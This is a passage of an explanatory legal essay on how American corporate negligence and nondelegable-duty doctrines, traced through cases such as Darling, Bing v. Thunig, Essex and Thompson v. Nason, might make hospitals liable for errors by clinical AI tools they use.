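# Hospitals' Legal Duties to Supervise Clinical AI Tools: Corporate Negligence and Nondelegable Duty

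## How hospitals came to owe patients duties of their own

Corporate negligence is an American legal doctrine that makes a hospital directly liable to a patient when it fails in its own duties, such as choosing competent doctors and overseeing their work. It differs from vicarious liability, under which a hospital pays for another person's mistake because of its relationship with that person, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. Judges made most of this law state by state, so the rules vary, and one state's decisions don't bind another state's courts.

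Hospital doctors now work with clinical AI tools, software that uses a trained model to predict, detect, draft, recommend or decide something in a patient's care. Courts in many states settled decades ago that hospitals must supervise their doctors. The question now is what these hospitals owe their patients when software does part of the doctors' work.

### Negligence, employees and contractors

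A patient who sues for negligence has to prove four things: that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, that the defendant breached that duty by failing to act reasonably, that the breach caused an injury, and that the injury did harm for which a court can award money. A nurse who forgets to check a drip has breached a duty, but if the patient would have died that night anyway, the claim for the death fails because the breach did not cause it.

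An employer is liable for its employees' negligence on the job, even if the employer was not at fault. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). It does not ordinarily cover independent contractors, who do a job for someone without giving up control over how they do it. This exception mattered to hospitals because, in the traditional American arrangement, they did not employ their doctors. They granted them privileges, which are permission to perform specified kinds of care there for a limited period. The hospital supplied the beds, the operating room and the nurses, while the doctor treated the patient and sent a separate bill. If the doctor was negligent, the patient's claim was against the doctor.

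Apparent agency closes part of that gap by making a hospital vicariously liable for an independent contractor whom the patient reasonably believed was acting for the hospital. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *Clark v. Southview Hosp. & Family Health Ctr* (1994) shows how broadly courts can apply it. Kimberly Sierra, twenty-six, drove herself to Southview's emergency room with an asthma attack early one morning in August 1986 and died before noon. The doctor on duty owned a company that staffed the emergency room under a contract that called the company an independent contractor. Southview's advertising did not mention the company, and the hospital had told Sierra's mother that it had doctors there around the clock.

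The court voted four to three to reinstate a jury's verdict against the hospital. The majority held that a hospital was liable if it held itself out to the public as a provider of medical services and the patient, without notice to the contrary, looked to the hospital and not to a particular doctor for care. Signs in the emergency room would rarely count as notice, since a patient who has already arrived in distress has no real choice left. Chief Justice Moyer, dissenting, asked whether every hospital holds itself out this way simply by putting up a sign that reads "hospital", and complained that the majority had turned hospitals into virtual insurers of doctors they did not employ. His first point is fair, but the second overstates things a little, because the patient must still prove that the doctor was negligent. A hospital's liability for its employees also requires that a person was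 careless, which is awkward to apply when the mistake came from a program.

### Charitable immunity and *Bing v. Thunig*

For a long time, hospitals had much broader protection than the contractor rule gave them. In the nineteenth century, as the Supreme Court of Ohio recounted, people of means had their doctors treat them at home, and hospitals were crowded, dirty charities for the poor. The country had only 178 hospitals in 1873. In 1876, a Massachusetts court held that a charity patient could not recover from a hospital for a student doctor's negligent operation, reasoning that donations formed a trust fund that could not be used to pay damages. Other states followed with their own theories. The Massachusetts judges had relied on English authority that English courts had already repudiated, as Judge Fuld of New York's highest court pointed out in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957).

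Benjamin Cardozo gave the best-known account of the old rule in *Schloendorff v Society of N.Y. Hosp* (1914), a decision of the Court of Appeals of New York. Mary Schloendorff, who paid seven dollars a week for board, agreed to an examination under ether and, by her account, told the staff not to operate. Surgeons removed a tumor while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost several fingers. Because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, the Court of Appeals had to take her account as true, but it still ruled for the hospital.

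Earlier courts had offered two grounds for the exemption. The first was that a patient who accepts charity waives the right to sue, but Cardozo conceded that this could hardly apply to a woman who had forbidden the operation she was suing over. He relied instead on the second, that the doctors were not the hospital's servants. The hospital undertook merely "to procure them to act upon their own responsibility". He treated nurses the same way when they carried out a doctor's orders.

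Under Cardozo's contractor theory, a hospital was protected only if it had taken due care in selecting the doctor. He also wrote that if a patient's struggles or outcries had alerted the administrative staff that surgeons were defying her wishes, a hospital that let them continue might well become a party to the wrong. These conditions outlined a duty to choose doctors carefully and a duty to act on warnings, half a century before any court based a theory of hospital liability on them.

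Under this rule, New York judges came to hold hospitals liable for their employees' "administrative" acts but not their "medical" ones, a distinction that made little sense. They classed giving blood to the wrong patient as administrative, but giving the wrong blood to the right patient as medical. In *Bing*, a hospital anesthetist and a nurse painted Isabel Bing's skin with a flammable antiseptic before surgery, and some of it dripped onto the sheet beneath her. The nurses had instructions to look for stained linen and remove it, but they did not look. At least fifteen minutes later, the surgeon applied a heated cautery, the vapor ignited, and Bing was severely burned. An intermediate court threw out her verdict against the hospital because preparing the skin was part of the operation and therefore medical.

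Fuld declined to argue about the label and abolished the exemption. A hospital would be liable, like any other employer, if the careless person was an employee acting within the scope of the job. The old fear that a single large award might ruin a charity had faded, since hospitals could insure themselves and the judges had heard of no calamities in the states that had already dropped immunity. Fuld wrote that Cardozo's picture of a hospital that only procures doctors "no longer reflects the fact". Hospitals kept salaried staff, charged for treatment and sued over unpaid bills, and a person who goes to one "expects that the hospital will attempt to cure him".

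*Bing v. Thunig* made New York hospitals liable for the negligence of employees such as nurses, but it did not give them a duty to supervise independent surgeons.

### *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*

That step came eight years later in Illinois, in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). According to the Supreme Court of Illinois' opinion, Dorrence Darling, aged eighteen, broke his leg playing college football on November 5, 1960, and went to the hospital's emergency room. Dr. John Alexander, who was on emergency call that day, applied traction and put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling was soon in great pain. His toes, which stuck out of the cast, swelled and turned dark, and in time they went cold and lost feeling. Alexander notched the cast around the toes on the second day and cut it back about three inches on the third. On the fourth, he split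 its sides with a saw and cut the leg on both sides. Nurses and others saw blood and seepage, and one witness testified that the stench in the room was the worst he had smelled since World War II.

Darling stayed there until November 19, when he moved to Barnes Hospital in St. Louis. The head of orthopedic surgery found considerable dead tissue in the leg and concluded that pressure from swelling or bleeding inside the cast had interfered with circulation. Several operations failed to save the leg, and surgeons amputated it eight inches below the knee. Alexander settled for $40,000. The jury returned a verdict of $150,000 against the hospital, which the trial court reduced by the settlement amount to $110,000.

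The hospital's defense restated Cardozo's theory. Its lawyers argued that only an individual can hold a license to practice medicine, so a hospital has no power to "forbid or command any act by a physician". In their view, a hospital need only pick its doctors with reasonable care, as long as nothing suggests that one of them is incompetent. They also argued that the customary practice of hospitals in the area defined the hospital's duty.

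Justice Schaefer, writing for the court, rejected both arguments. He quoted Fuld's passage from *Bing* at length and adopted its view that a hospital does undertake to treat the patient, acting through its doctors and nurses. The jury had seen accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws, which showed that the profession thought hospitals could and should "assume certain responsibilities for the care of the patient". Custom was relevant evidence of what was feasible, but it could never be conclusive, because an entire profession may be slow to adopt new precautions. By analogy, if a hospital sued over an AI tool showed that other hospitals monitor their tools no more closely than it does, a jury could still find that all of them do too little.

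The court upheld the verdict on two grounds. First, skilled nurses would have recognized the failing circulation and known that the damage would become irreversible within hours. They had a duty to tell the attending physician and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities. Second, nobody disputed that the hospital had neither reviewed Alexander's work nor required him to consult a specialist, and the jury could reasonably find that this omission was negligent. The opinion also ended what was left of charitable immunity in Illinois, both for Darling's case and for future cases.

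Mitchell Wiet, a former general counsel of a large Chicago hospital, called the *Darling* decision a "Big Bang". Wiet (2005) writes in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy* that Fuld's reasoning had widened vicarious liability in New York, and that the Illinois judges used it to create direct liability for the first time. By 2005, more than 340 state and federal decisions had cited the case against this fifty-bed rural hospital.

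The holding is narrower than that reputation. Under Illinois procedure, one valid ground was enough to uphold the verdict, so the court examined two of the roughly thirty alleged failures that had gone to the jury. The nurses' silence could support a verdict based on the hospital's ordinary liability for its employees, much as in *Bing*, and Wiet himself classes failures to go up the chain of command under agency liability. The lack of review and consultation was different because it was a failure of the hospital as an institution. Corporate negligence developed mainly from that failure, and courts in other states adopted the doctrine at different times and in different forms. Pennsylvania's, for example, divided a hospital's duties into four categories in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991).

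### The tools hospitals now have to supervise

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72 percent of physicians who answered the question said they used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81 percent also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Both figures include billing and translation software, and both cover doctors in private offices as well as hospitals.

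The nurses in *Darling* could see the condition of the patient's toes and had someone to report it to. With software, much also depends on who sees the output and who can act on it.

Risk scores are the most established kind of clinical AI tool in hospitals. A model reads the patient's electronic record and estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis or a return to hospital after discharge. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, reported that 71 percent of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive models built into their record systems, or launched from them, in 2024. A nurse or doctor sees the score or an alert; the nurse can call the doctor, who can order tests or treatment. The person who sets the alert threshold may never visit the ward, but decides which patients come to the staff's attention.

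Image triage software examines scans as they arrive and moves suspected emergencies, such as a bleed in the brain, to the front of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist sees both the flag and the scan and can disagree with the software. If the software misses an emergency, the radiologist gets no alert and the scan stays in its usual place in the queue.

Note-drafting software listens to a visit or reads the chart, then writes a progress note, discharge instructions or an answer to a patient's message. In the message tools described by the trade publication HIT Consultant, the software drafts a reply and a clinician reviews it. That clinician is usually the only person who sees the text while it is still a draft. After the clinician signs it, the next doctor reads it as part of the record and the patient reads it as advice from the clinic, and either may act on a mistake the reviewer did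 not correct.

Language-model advice has grown fastest. A doctor types a question and gets back a summary of the research or a suggestion about the case. In the American Medical Association survey, 39 percent of physicians used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, three times the share two years before. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) also reports a shift from paperwork towards everyday clinical decisions. Often only the doctor sees the answer and can check it before acting. A hospital may know little about what its doctors ask on their own phones, but it can hardly say the same of a model it has connected to its own records. Hospitals can now make that connection through the link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and the widely used Epic record system, which Bruce (2026) covers in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration*.

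Systems that prescribe within limits are still rare. The software chooses from a fixed list of drugs for a fixed set of conditions and issues or renews the prescription itself. Depending on the rules, a doctor may approve each prescription first or review it only afterwards. When review comes afterwards, the pharmacist and the patient see the prescription before any doctor does, and the main protection against a bad choice is the limits written into the system.

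Patients are badly placed to catch errors from these tools. Mukherjee (2026) reports in *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* that nearly half of American adults do not know whether anyone has used AI in their care. Patients who do not know a tool is in use cannot question its output or ask a doctor to check it.

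## What makes a duty nondelegable, and whether software can be a delegate

A duty is nondelegable if a hospital stays legally responsible for it even after paying someone else to perform it. The name is a little misleading, because hospitals delegate these duties every day. In *Simmons v. Tuomey Regional Medical Center*, the Supreme Court of South Carolina explained, "It actually is the liability, not the duty, that is not delegable" (Waller, 2000).

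American judges use "nondelegable duty" for both vicarious and direct liability. When the duty is vicarious, a patient must prove that a contractor was careless but need not prove anything against the hospital. The direct duty covers matters such as staffing and oversight, and it requires proof that the hospital itself was careless. The hospital does not discharge this duty by hiring a competent contractor.

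When a doctor makes a mistake that the hospital should have prevented, the patient can often rely on both corporate negligence and nondelegable duty. The distinction between them matters more when the mistake came from a program and perhaps no person was careless.

### *Essex* and the Washington licensing rules

The Supreme Court of Washington distinguished the two kinds of liability in *Estate of Essex v. Grant County Pub. Hosp. Dist. No. 1* (2024), a unanimous opinion by Chief Justice González. Cindy Essex went to Samaritan Hospital's emergency room with unbearable pain in her left shoulder. She was incoherent, so her mother signed the consent form, which told patients to look to the attending physicians for the interpretation of tests and warned that some doctors might be independent contractors.

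Dr. Christopher Davis, a contractor, ordered x-rays and a CT scan. Dr. Irene Cruite, a contract radiologist, interpreted them and reported a swollen stomach that suggested a blockage. She recommended draining the stomach with a tube. Davis accepted her diagnosis and arranged a transfer to another hospital. While Essex waited, her pain returned to ten out of ten and a nurse noticed bruising on her upper arms, but no one appears to have told Davis about either.

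At the second hospital, nurses saw darkening redness on Essex's arm and chest. Dr. Stephen Wiest reviewed Samaritan's CT scan and found soft-tissue changes that Cruite had not reported. Essex had necrotizing fasciitis, an aggressive soft-tissue infection, and by the time a surgeon operated, she could not survive it. She died less than twenty-four hours after arriving at Samaritan.

Her estate sued the doctors and the hospital. Washington's Court of Appeals held that a hospital could be liable for the negligence of doctors it did not employ only under apparent agency. It also ruled for the hospital on corporate negligence. The state Supreme Court reversed both rulings.

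On vicarious liability, González relied on two licensing regulations. Under one, a hospital need not offer emergency care, but one that does must be able to triage and screen patients around the clock. It must also define the qualifications and oversight of its emergency staff, use policies that set standards of care, and have the necessary equipment, supplies and services immediately available. The other regulation makes hospital leaders responsible for practitioner oversight in specialty services and for giving all patients "access to safe and appropriate care". González concluded that the regulations together create a nondelegable duty. A hospital may have contractors perform the duty, but remains vicariously liable if they perform it negligently. This is a large inference from rules about policies and staffing, and González explained it only briefly.

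For the general principle, the court in González cited comment b to section 57 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which an earlier Washington decision had quoted. Under that comment, a party with a nondelegable duty is vicariously liable for a contractor's negligent performance of it, absent special circumstances. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it binds only courts that have adopted it. California's standard civil jury instructions, CACI (2004), similarly require a wrong by the party hired. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant hired a third party to do the job, that the third party did something wrongful in breach of the duty, and that this was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

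González then dealt with corporate negligence as a separate claim. Forty years earlier, in *Pedroza v. Bryant*, the same court had described that doctrine as a nondelegable duty too, one "owed directly to the patient", which helps explain why the two are easy to confuse. The estate's evidence on this claim concerned Samaritan's training and oversight of its own nurses, not who employed the doctors. Two expert witnesses, an emergency nurse and a physician, faulted that training and oversight because the nurses had not taken complete vital signs or recognized signs of sepsis. The physician thought earlier surgery would probably have saved Essex's life. Samaritan's lawyers answered that Davis would have treated her no differently if the nurses had told him more. The court held that a jury should decide the claim, measuring the hospital's conduct against that of an average, competent health care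 facility in similar circumstances.

*Hospital Liability for Independent Contractors* (2025), a commentary in a psychiatry and law journal, mixes up the two rulings. It reports that the court dismissed the corporate negligence claim, but the court revived that claim.

The case went back for trial, and no jury had yet found Davis, Cruite or the hospital negligent. The court declined to say whether the hospital might also be liable under the ordinary law of delegation between principals and agents. It accepted that whether a task is an "inherent function" of a hospital may help to show which duties are nondelegable, but did not say how. It also did not decide whether the duty extends beyond emergency services. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Expansion of Hospital Tort Liability in Washington*, thought it might extend to other hospital-based contractors.

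### Alaska, South Carolina and the states that refuse

The Supreme Court of Alaska imposed a vicarious duty of this kind thirty-seven years before *Essex*. In May 1981, sixteen-year-old Brett Jackson fell from a cliff, and a helicopter took him to Fairbanks Memorial Hospital. An emergency doctor supplied by a separate company ordered several tests, but none that could have revealed damage to the blood vessels of his kidneys. Nobody found the damage for nine or ten hours, and Jackson lost both kidneys. He did not allege that the hospital had chosen or supervised the doctor badly, so his claim on this point was purely vicarious.

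The hospital's lawyers argued that doctors, not hospitals, have a duty to practice medicine carefully, and that a hospital cannot delegate a duty it never had. Burke (1987), in *Jackson v. Power*, agreed that the hospital must first have a duty, but found one in the state's licensing regulations, the hospital's accreditation standards and its own bylaws. He compared emergency patients to the passengers of an Alaskan airline, which remained responsible for them even when a smaller carrier flew part of its route. The hospital could provide the doctor "through any means at its disposal", but it would still be responsible for the care. This applied only when a patient came to the hospital itself for care and the hospital supplied the doctor, not when patients met their own doctors there.

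Alaska's legislature later narrowed the rule. Under Alaska Statutes' *Civil liability of hospitals for certain physicians* (2018), a hospital is not vicariously liable for a contract emergency doctor if it gives notice of the doctor's status and the doctor carries the required insurance. The hospital still has a direct duty to use reasonable care in granting privileges, reviewing them regularly and restricting them where appropriate. The state's judges also refused a family's request to extend *Jackson* to operating rooms in *Fletcher v. South Peninsula Hospital* (Fabe, 2003).

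South Carolina adopted a weaker version in *Simmons*. One of the two patients in the case, P.J. McBride, had hurt his head in a moped accident. According to his daughter, the emergency doctors sent him home without treating a serious wound, apparently because they took his confusion for drunkenness, and he died about six weeks later. She had signed a form stating in capital letters that the doctors were not hospital employees, but said she was too upset to read it. The intermediate court had imposed an absolute duty, but Waller adopted a test much like Ohio's in *Clark*, under which the patient must also show that a person in similar circumstances would reasonably have taken the doctor for an employee. The next year, in *Osborne v. Adams*, the same court applied *Simmons* to a premature baby's treatment in a neonatal unit.

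In *Renown Health, Inc. v. Vanderford* (Parraguirre, 2010), the Supreme Court of Nevada pointed out that this is apparent agency under another name. The case concerned a boy whose mother took him to the same emergency room four times before doctors diagnosed the meningitis that left him with brain damage. The court called an absolute nondelegable duty "essentially a strict liability concept" and left any such rule to the legislature, though the patient could still try to prove apparent agency. The strict liability label is accurate for the hospital, which would pay without being at fault, but someone must still have been negligent in providing the care.

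Courts in other states have also refused to impose a nondelegable duty on hospitals. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Baptist Mem'l Hosp. Sys. v. Sampson* (1998), emergency doctors sent home a woman with a poisonous spider bite, and she ended up in intensive care elsewhere. The court ruled for the hospital because she had not offered enough evidence of apparent agency. It saw no need for a nondelegable duty, since a patient can sue the doctor and also the hospital for breaching duties it owes her directly. A Missouri appeals court rejected the doctrine too. In Florida, one appeals court had accepted it for emergency care, but *Hospitals and the Non-Delegable Duty of Care*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes a later decision that found no such implied duty in state law.

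Montana's refusal is the most relevant to scans. Alfred Milliron's family doctor sent him to a small rural hospital as an outpatient for a special x-ray. He reacted badly to the dye and suffered serious neurological damage. In *Estates of Milliron v Francke*, McDonough (1990) held that the hospital was not liable for the contract radiologist, because the duty to treat Milliron originally belonged to the family doctor. Milliron had not come in as an emergency, and he knew beforehand who the radiologist would be.

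Counts of the states that accept the doctrine vary with what each source considers nondelegable. In 1998 the Alaska Supreme Court described Alaska as the only state that accepted it. After *Essex*, Radiology Business's *State Supreme Court ruling holds hospitals accountable for mistakes* listed South Carolina, Michigan, Maryland and Iowa alongside Washington, but not Alaska. In *Memorandum of Decision Denying Directed Verdict of Vicarious Liability Claim* (2023), Connecticut trial judge Moukawsher held that hospitals owe nondelegable duties to emergency patients, though a trial ruling does not bind other courts. Most states use apparent agency instead, and Minnesota recently joined them, according to *Apparent Authority* (2022), a law review note.

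Judges on the two sides have often relied on much the same rules. Burke and Parraguirre, for example, both cited the same accreditation body's emergency standards. Burke thought the standards showed that the hospital had taken on providing emergency care, while Parraguirre thought they showed that it sets policy, oversees the work and leaves the medicine to professionals. On Parraguirre's view, a hospital that uses an AI tool would oversee it and owe only the direct duty.

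### *Woodland* and the five features

None of these American opinions offers much of a general test for deciding which duties are nondelegable. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court supplied one in a case about a swimming lesson. American courts are free to ignore it, and despite its name it has no connection with Cindy Essex. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school lesson at a public pool and suffered a serious brain injury. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an outside business that the education authority had hired. Sumption (2013), in *Woodland v Essex County Council*, allowed her claim against the authority to go ahead. Leaving aside older cases about dangerous work and public highways, he found five features in the cases where a defendant owes such a duty:

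1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and implies a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has delegated an integral part of the duty to a third party, who exercises the defendant's care of the claimant, and the control that goes with it, for that purpose.
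5. The third party has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral matter.

In Lord Sumption's account, the defendant's liability is personal, not vicarious. Lady Hale agreed, saying that the authority would be liable because it had its own duty to see that whoever did the work did it without fault. English law therefore describes this duty as direct, though in practice it works much like Washington's vicarious one. A careful defendant can still be liable, but the claimant must show that the person doing the work was careless.

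An emergency patient whose scan goes to a program is plainly vulnerable, in the hospital's care and unable to choose who or what reads the scan. It is less clear whether the program is a "third party", because Sumption was describing people and businesses who take charge of a person for a while. He also approved an earlier decision that a hospital was not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the patient was not under that hospital's care. By analogy, a hospital in England would have a good defense if it merely ran scans through its software for an outside clinic, but it would not have that defense for a patient in its own emergency room.

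### The argument for treating an AI tool as a delegate

None of these decisions concerned an AI tool, so applying them to one is argument by analogy. The argument for vicarious liability runs as follows:

1. The hospital owes the patient a duty to provide a certain kind of care.
2. It gave part of that care to another to perform.
3. The other performed it negligently and injured the patient.
4. The hospital is therefore liable, however careful it was.

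Whether a hospital owes a nondelegable duty depends on the state and the service. Washington imposes one for emergency care, while Nevada and Texas reject the argument outright. Montana's decision suggests that the argument would also fail there for outpatients whose own doctors refer them for a scan. New AI rules could someday create such duties, since *Essex* shows that a court can find one in ordinary licensing regulations.

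Whether a hospital has delegated care to software depends on how staff use the tool. Software looks more like equipment when it moves a scan up the queue for a radiologist to read, or produces a risk score that a nurse considers along with the patient's vital signs. It resembles a delegate only when it does a job that a person would otherwise have done and nobody repeats the work. Even then, the other party in a legal delegation is a person or a company, and a company that licenses a program to a hospital may have supplied a product without agreeing to read scans.

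The premise about negligence is the weakest. Software owes nobody a duty of care, and no one can sue it. In an English case, Sumption quoted an earlier judge's view that a hospital can breach its own duty through the acts of staff who owe the patient no separate duty. That view would answer the objection that software has no duties, but the judge was still talking about negligent acts. A wrong answer is not necessarily negligent, even from a human, because competent radiologists sometimes miss things.

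### Three ways to repair it

One solution is to look for negligence by the vendor, the company that built and maintains the tool. It may have trained the model on too few cases of a disease, skipped a test or ignored reports of missed diagnoses. This approach needs the least change in the law, because section 57 and the California instruction are written for delegates that are legal persons hired by the hospital, as the vendor is.

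Under *Woodland*, the negligence must lie in the very function the hospital delegated. A vendor could object that it took on only the writing of software, and that carelessness in that work two years before the patient arrived is not carelessness in reading the patient's scan. Relying on the vendor's negligence also leaves out every case in which the vendor did its work properly and the tool still missed something a competent doctor would have seen. Where the vendor was careless, the patient would need access to training data and test results to prove it.

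Another solution is to treat the tool's output as the hospital's own act rather than a delegate's, because the hospital chose the software, set it up and put its output in front of the staff. *Simmons* offers some support for this view. Hospital lawyers there argued that hospitals don't practice medicine, and Waller replied that the practice of medicine includes countless administrative decisions, including the choice of medical equipment.

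This settles whose act it was, but not whether the act was careless. If a wrong output is enough for liability, the hospital is strictly liable for errors that would not be negligent if a doctor made them. Nevada's judges declined to create even the milder rule for contractors. If the patient must show that the hospital bought or supervised the tool carelessly, the claim becomes one for corporate negligence. Waller also conceded that a hospital may not itself decide what dose a patient receives, so it is awkward to call a program's dosing advice the hospital's own medical act.

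The remaining solution is to ask whether the care met the standard required of a human doing the same job. If a reasonably competent radiologist would have reported the finding, the hospital is liable, whether a person or software read the image. Expert witnesses already answer that question in ordinary malpractice trials, and the patient would not have to prove anything about how the software works.

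It also fits the reasons judges have given for the doctrine. Burke could not see why liability should depend on an emergency doctor's employment status. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale imagined three girls at different schools, each hurt in a careless swimming lesson, and doubted that an ordinary person would understand why only one of them could not sue her school. Her example could as easily involve three patients with the same missed infection, where the first hospital employed a radiologist, the second hired one on contract and the third licensed a program.

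A radiologist gets no credit in court for a thousand correct readings, so it isn't very persuasive to object that the test is unfair to a hospital whose program makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist but different ones. A better objection is that the test removes carelessness from the law of negligence. When a jury finds that a radiologist fell below the standard, it is judging what a person did with the knowledge and attention that person had. With software there may be no such person, and the human standard becomes a measure of the product. Washington's malpractice statute, as quoted in *Essex*, requires a failure of care by a "health care provider", which a program is not. The test could also be too lenient, because a hospital that buys a tool to detect what humans can't see might owe nothing when a fault stops the tool from detecting it.

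Of the three, the human standard is closest to the purpose of the vicarious duty, which is to spare patients from having to untangle a hospital's private arrangements, but it is a proposal for new law. A court staying within existing doctrine would have to look to the vendor, which would leave some patients without a claim they would have had against a human contractor.

### Replacing the radiologist in *Essex*

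Suppose Samaritan had licensed a program to read emergency CT scans and no radiologist checked its reports. The program describes the swollen stomach, suggests a blockage and does not mention the soft tissue. Davis relies on the program as he relied on Cruite, and everything else happens as before.

Under the vicarious duty, the estate's original claim would depend on whether a competent radiologist would have reported the changes. Wiest's finding helps the estate, but he looked at the scan after the nurses had seen redness on Essex's skin, which gave him a reason to examine the soft tissue. Cruite may not have had that reason, so experts would have to say what a radiologist should have noticed without it. If the jury found Cruite negligent, Samaritan would be liable for her mistake even if it had checked her credentials and record thoroughly.

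If the program takes the radiologist's place, the answer depends on how the court adapts the rule to software. If the court applied the human standard, the experts would argue about the same scan in much the same way. If it looked to the vendor, the estate would need evidence that the company had been careless, for example by selling the program for reading whole scans without testing it on soft-tissue infections. But if the vendor had sold it only for finding problems in the stomach and bowel, and said so clearly in the instructions, the vendor might have done nothing wrong, and the mistake would be using the program as a substitute for a radiologist. If the court treated the output as Samaritan's own act, it would have to decide whether an incorrect reading was enough to make Samaritan liable.

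The estate would have an easier claim if Davis, who is a doctor, was negligent in trusting the report when his patient's pain was so severe. Samaritan would then be vicariously liable for him under *Essex* as it stands. The same would apply if a radiologist had negligently approved the program's report, whether that person worked for the hospital or the vendor. Software raises a difficulty only where every human involved acted reasonably in relying on the program's output.

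Under the direct duty, nobody has to decide whether software can be negligent. The estate would ask what an average, competent hospital would have done before letting a program read emergency scans alone. Such a hospital would presumably have found out which conditions the program could detect, arranged for someone to look at the rest of the scan, and told Davis what the report did not cover. If Samaritan had done none of this, the estate would have a claim similar in form to the one about the nurses' training. The estate would need experts to testify that the hospital's oversight fell below the standard and that better oversight would have led to surgery in time.

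Hospitals would resist such evidence. In 2025 a dissenting justice on the Texas Supreme Court complained that experts would now testify in every malpractice case that some hospital policy could have prevented the doctor's mistake. Hospitals could easily make the same complaint about AI policies, since a lawyer can always suggest improvements after the event. The complaint is weaker when the hospital had no policy, or used a program for something the vendor had warned against.

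If Samaritan had tested the program properly, used it within its limits and monitored its results, the hospital would probably defeat the direct claim. If the vendor and Davis had also been careful, it might defeat the vicarious claim too, even though the program missed something that a competent radiologist would have reported. If Cruite had read the scan instead, an equally careful hospital could still have lost. Unless courts adopt something like the human standard, a Washington hospital could reduce its liability by replacing a contract radiologist with software. That would be an odd result for a doctrine that Waller defended partly because liability gives hospitals a strong incentive to prevent mistakes.

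## The four duties of corporate negligence and which of them reach an AI tool

A patient who sues a hospital for breaching its direct duty must show what the hospital should have done differently, but does not have to prove that a program was negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court wrote the best-known list of a hospital's direct duties in 1991, in a case about a blood-thinning drug.

### *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* and *Pedroza v. Bryant*

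On the morning of March 16, 1978, Linda Thompson's car collided with a school bus, and an ambulance took her to Nason Hospital with head and leg injuries. Her husband told the emergency staff that she took Coumadin, which slows clotting (*Thompson v. Nason Hospital*, Zappala, 1991). Dr. Edward Schultz, a general practitioner with privileges at the hospital, was there for his rounds, and a nurse asked him to see Thompson because she was already his patient. He had no specific training in dosing such drugs, so he called her cardiologist's office and spoke to an associate.

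By the next morning Thompson could not move her left foot or toes, and a surgeon found a sign of trouble in the brain. On the third day her doctors noted more bleeding and approved withholding the Coumadin but continued heparin, another drug that prevents clotting. By the fourth day she had lost all movement on her left side. Schultz transferred her to another hospital, where tests showed a large pool of blood in her brain.

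The Thompsons argued that Nason had ignored its own rule requiring senior staff to make sure doctors called in specialists when needed. Nason replied that it had no duty to supervise Mrs. Thompson's treatment and had learned of nothing exceptional that would justify stepping in. The trial judge dismissed the hospital from the case. The Supreme Court disagreed and left it to a jury to decide whether Nason had supervised her care negligently.

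Zappala sorted a hospital's duties into four groups, and cited a case from a different state for each:

1. **Equipment:** to use reasonable care in keeping facilities and equipment safe and adequate (Georgia).
2. **Selection:** to "select and retain only competent physicians" (Wisconsin).
3. **Oversight:** to oversee everyone who practices medicine within its walls (Illinois, in *Darling*).
4. **Rules:** to make, adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care (California).

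A hospital that breaches one of these duties is liable only if it had actual or constructive knowledge of the defect or procedure that caused the harm, and if its negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. Constructive knowledge means what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Because the hospital owes these duties directly to the patient, the patient need not prove that any third party was negligent.

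Justice Flaherty, joined by the chief justice, dissented. He thought the majority had made hospitals guarantors of doctors they did not employ, simply because hospitals had the money to pay, and that this would raise patients' costs. He also saw no logical way to confine the new liability to hospitals, and he was partly right. According to a law firm's guide, *Suing a Pennsylvania Hospital for Corporate Negligence*, the state's courts extended the doctrine to health maintenance organizations (insurers that arrange their members' care) in 1998 and to a medical professional corporation in 2009. In Washington, an appeals court refused in Bowman, an unpublished decision, to apply it to a urology practice because the practice was not a hospital. A patient harmed by an AI tool in a doctor's office might therefore have a corporate negligence claim in Pennsylvania but not in Washington.

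The Washington Supreme Court had adopted the doctrine seven years before *Thompson*, in *Pedroza v. Bryant* (1984). Maria Pedroza was thirty-five weeks pregnant in December 1978 when she developed headaches, swelling and high blood pressure, the classic symptoms of preeclampsia. Dr. Ben Bryant saw her at his private office and prescribed bed rest and aspirin. She arrived at Skagit Valley Hospital in a coma, and surgeons delivered her child, but she died. The hospital had already restricted Bryant's privileges so he could not treat her condition there without consulting a more qualified colleague.

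Her husband argued that the hospital should not have given Bryant privileges. The court agreed that a hospital must take care over the competence of its medical staff, pointing to the public's growing reliance on hospitals. But it ruled against him because, according to Casemine's *Corporate Negligence Reaffirmed*, the duty does not extend to people who were not under the hospital's care when the alleged negligence occurred. By analogy, a hospital that approves an AI tool for its wards would not owe this duty to someone whose doctor used the same tool in a private office.

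### The limit in *Edwards* and the argument over *Whittington*

The four duties are so broad that a lawyer could fit almost any medical mistake under one of them. An intermediate appeals court in Pennsylvania tried to prevent that in a case about an infected hand.

Charles Edwards, who had an artificial hip, went to Brandywine Hospital in August 1986 with hip pain. Nurses put an intravenous device in his left hand and left it there for three or four days. He developed a staph infection that apparently spread to the hip, and after two years of treatment his doctors removed the artificial joint. In *Edwards v. Brandywine Hosp*, Olszewski (1995) explained that a patient must show more than one person's mistake, because *Thompson* "contemplates a kind of systemic negligence". His examples were a hospital that knows a doctor is incompetent but lets the doctor keep practicing, and a hospital that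 should realize its patients routinely get infections from catheters left in too long but makes no rule about moving them.

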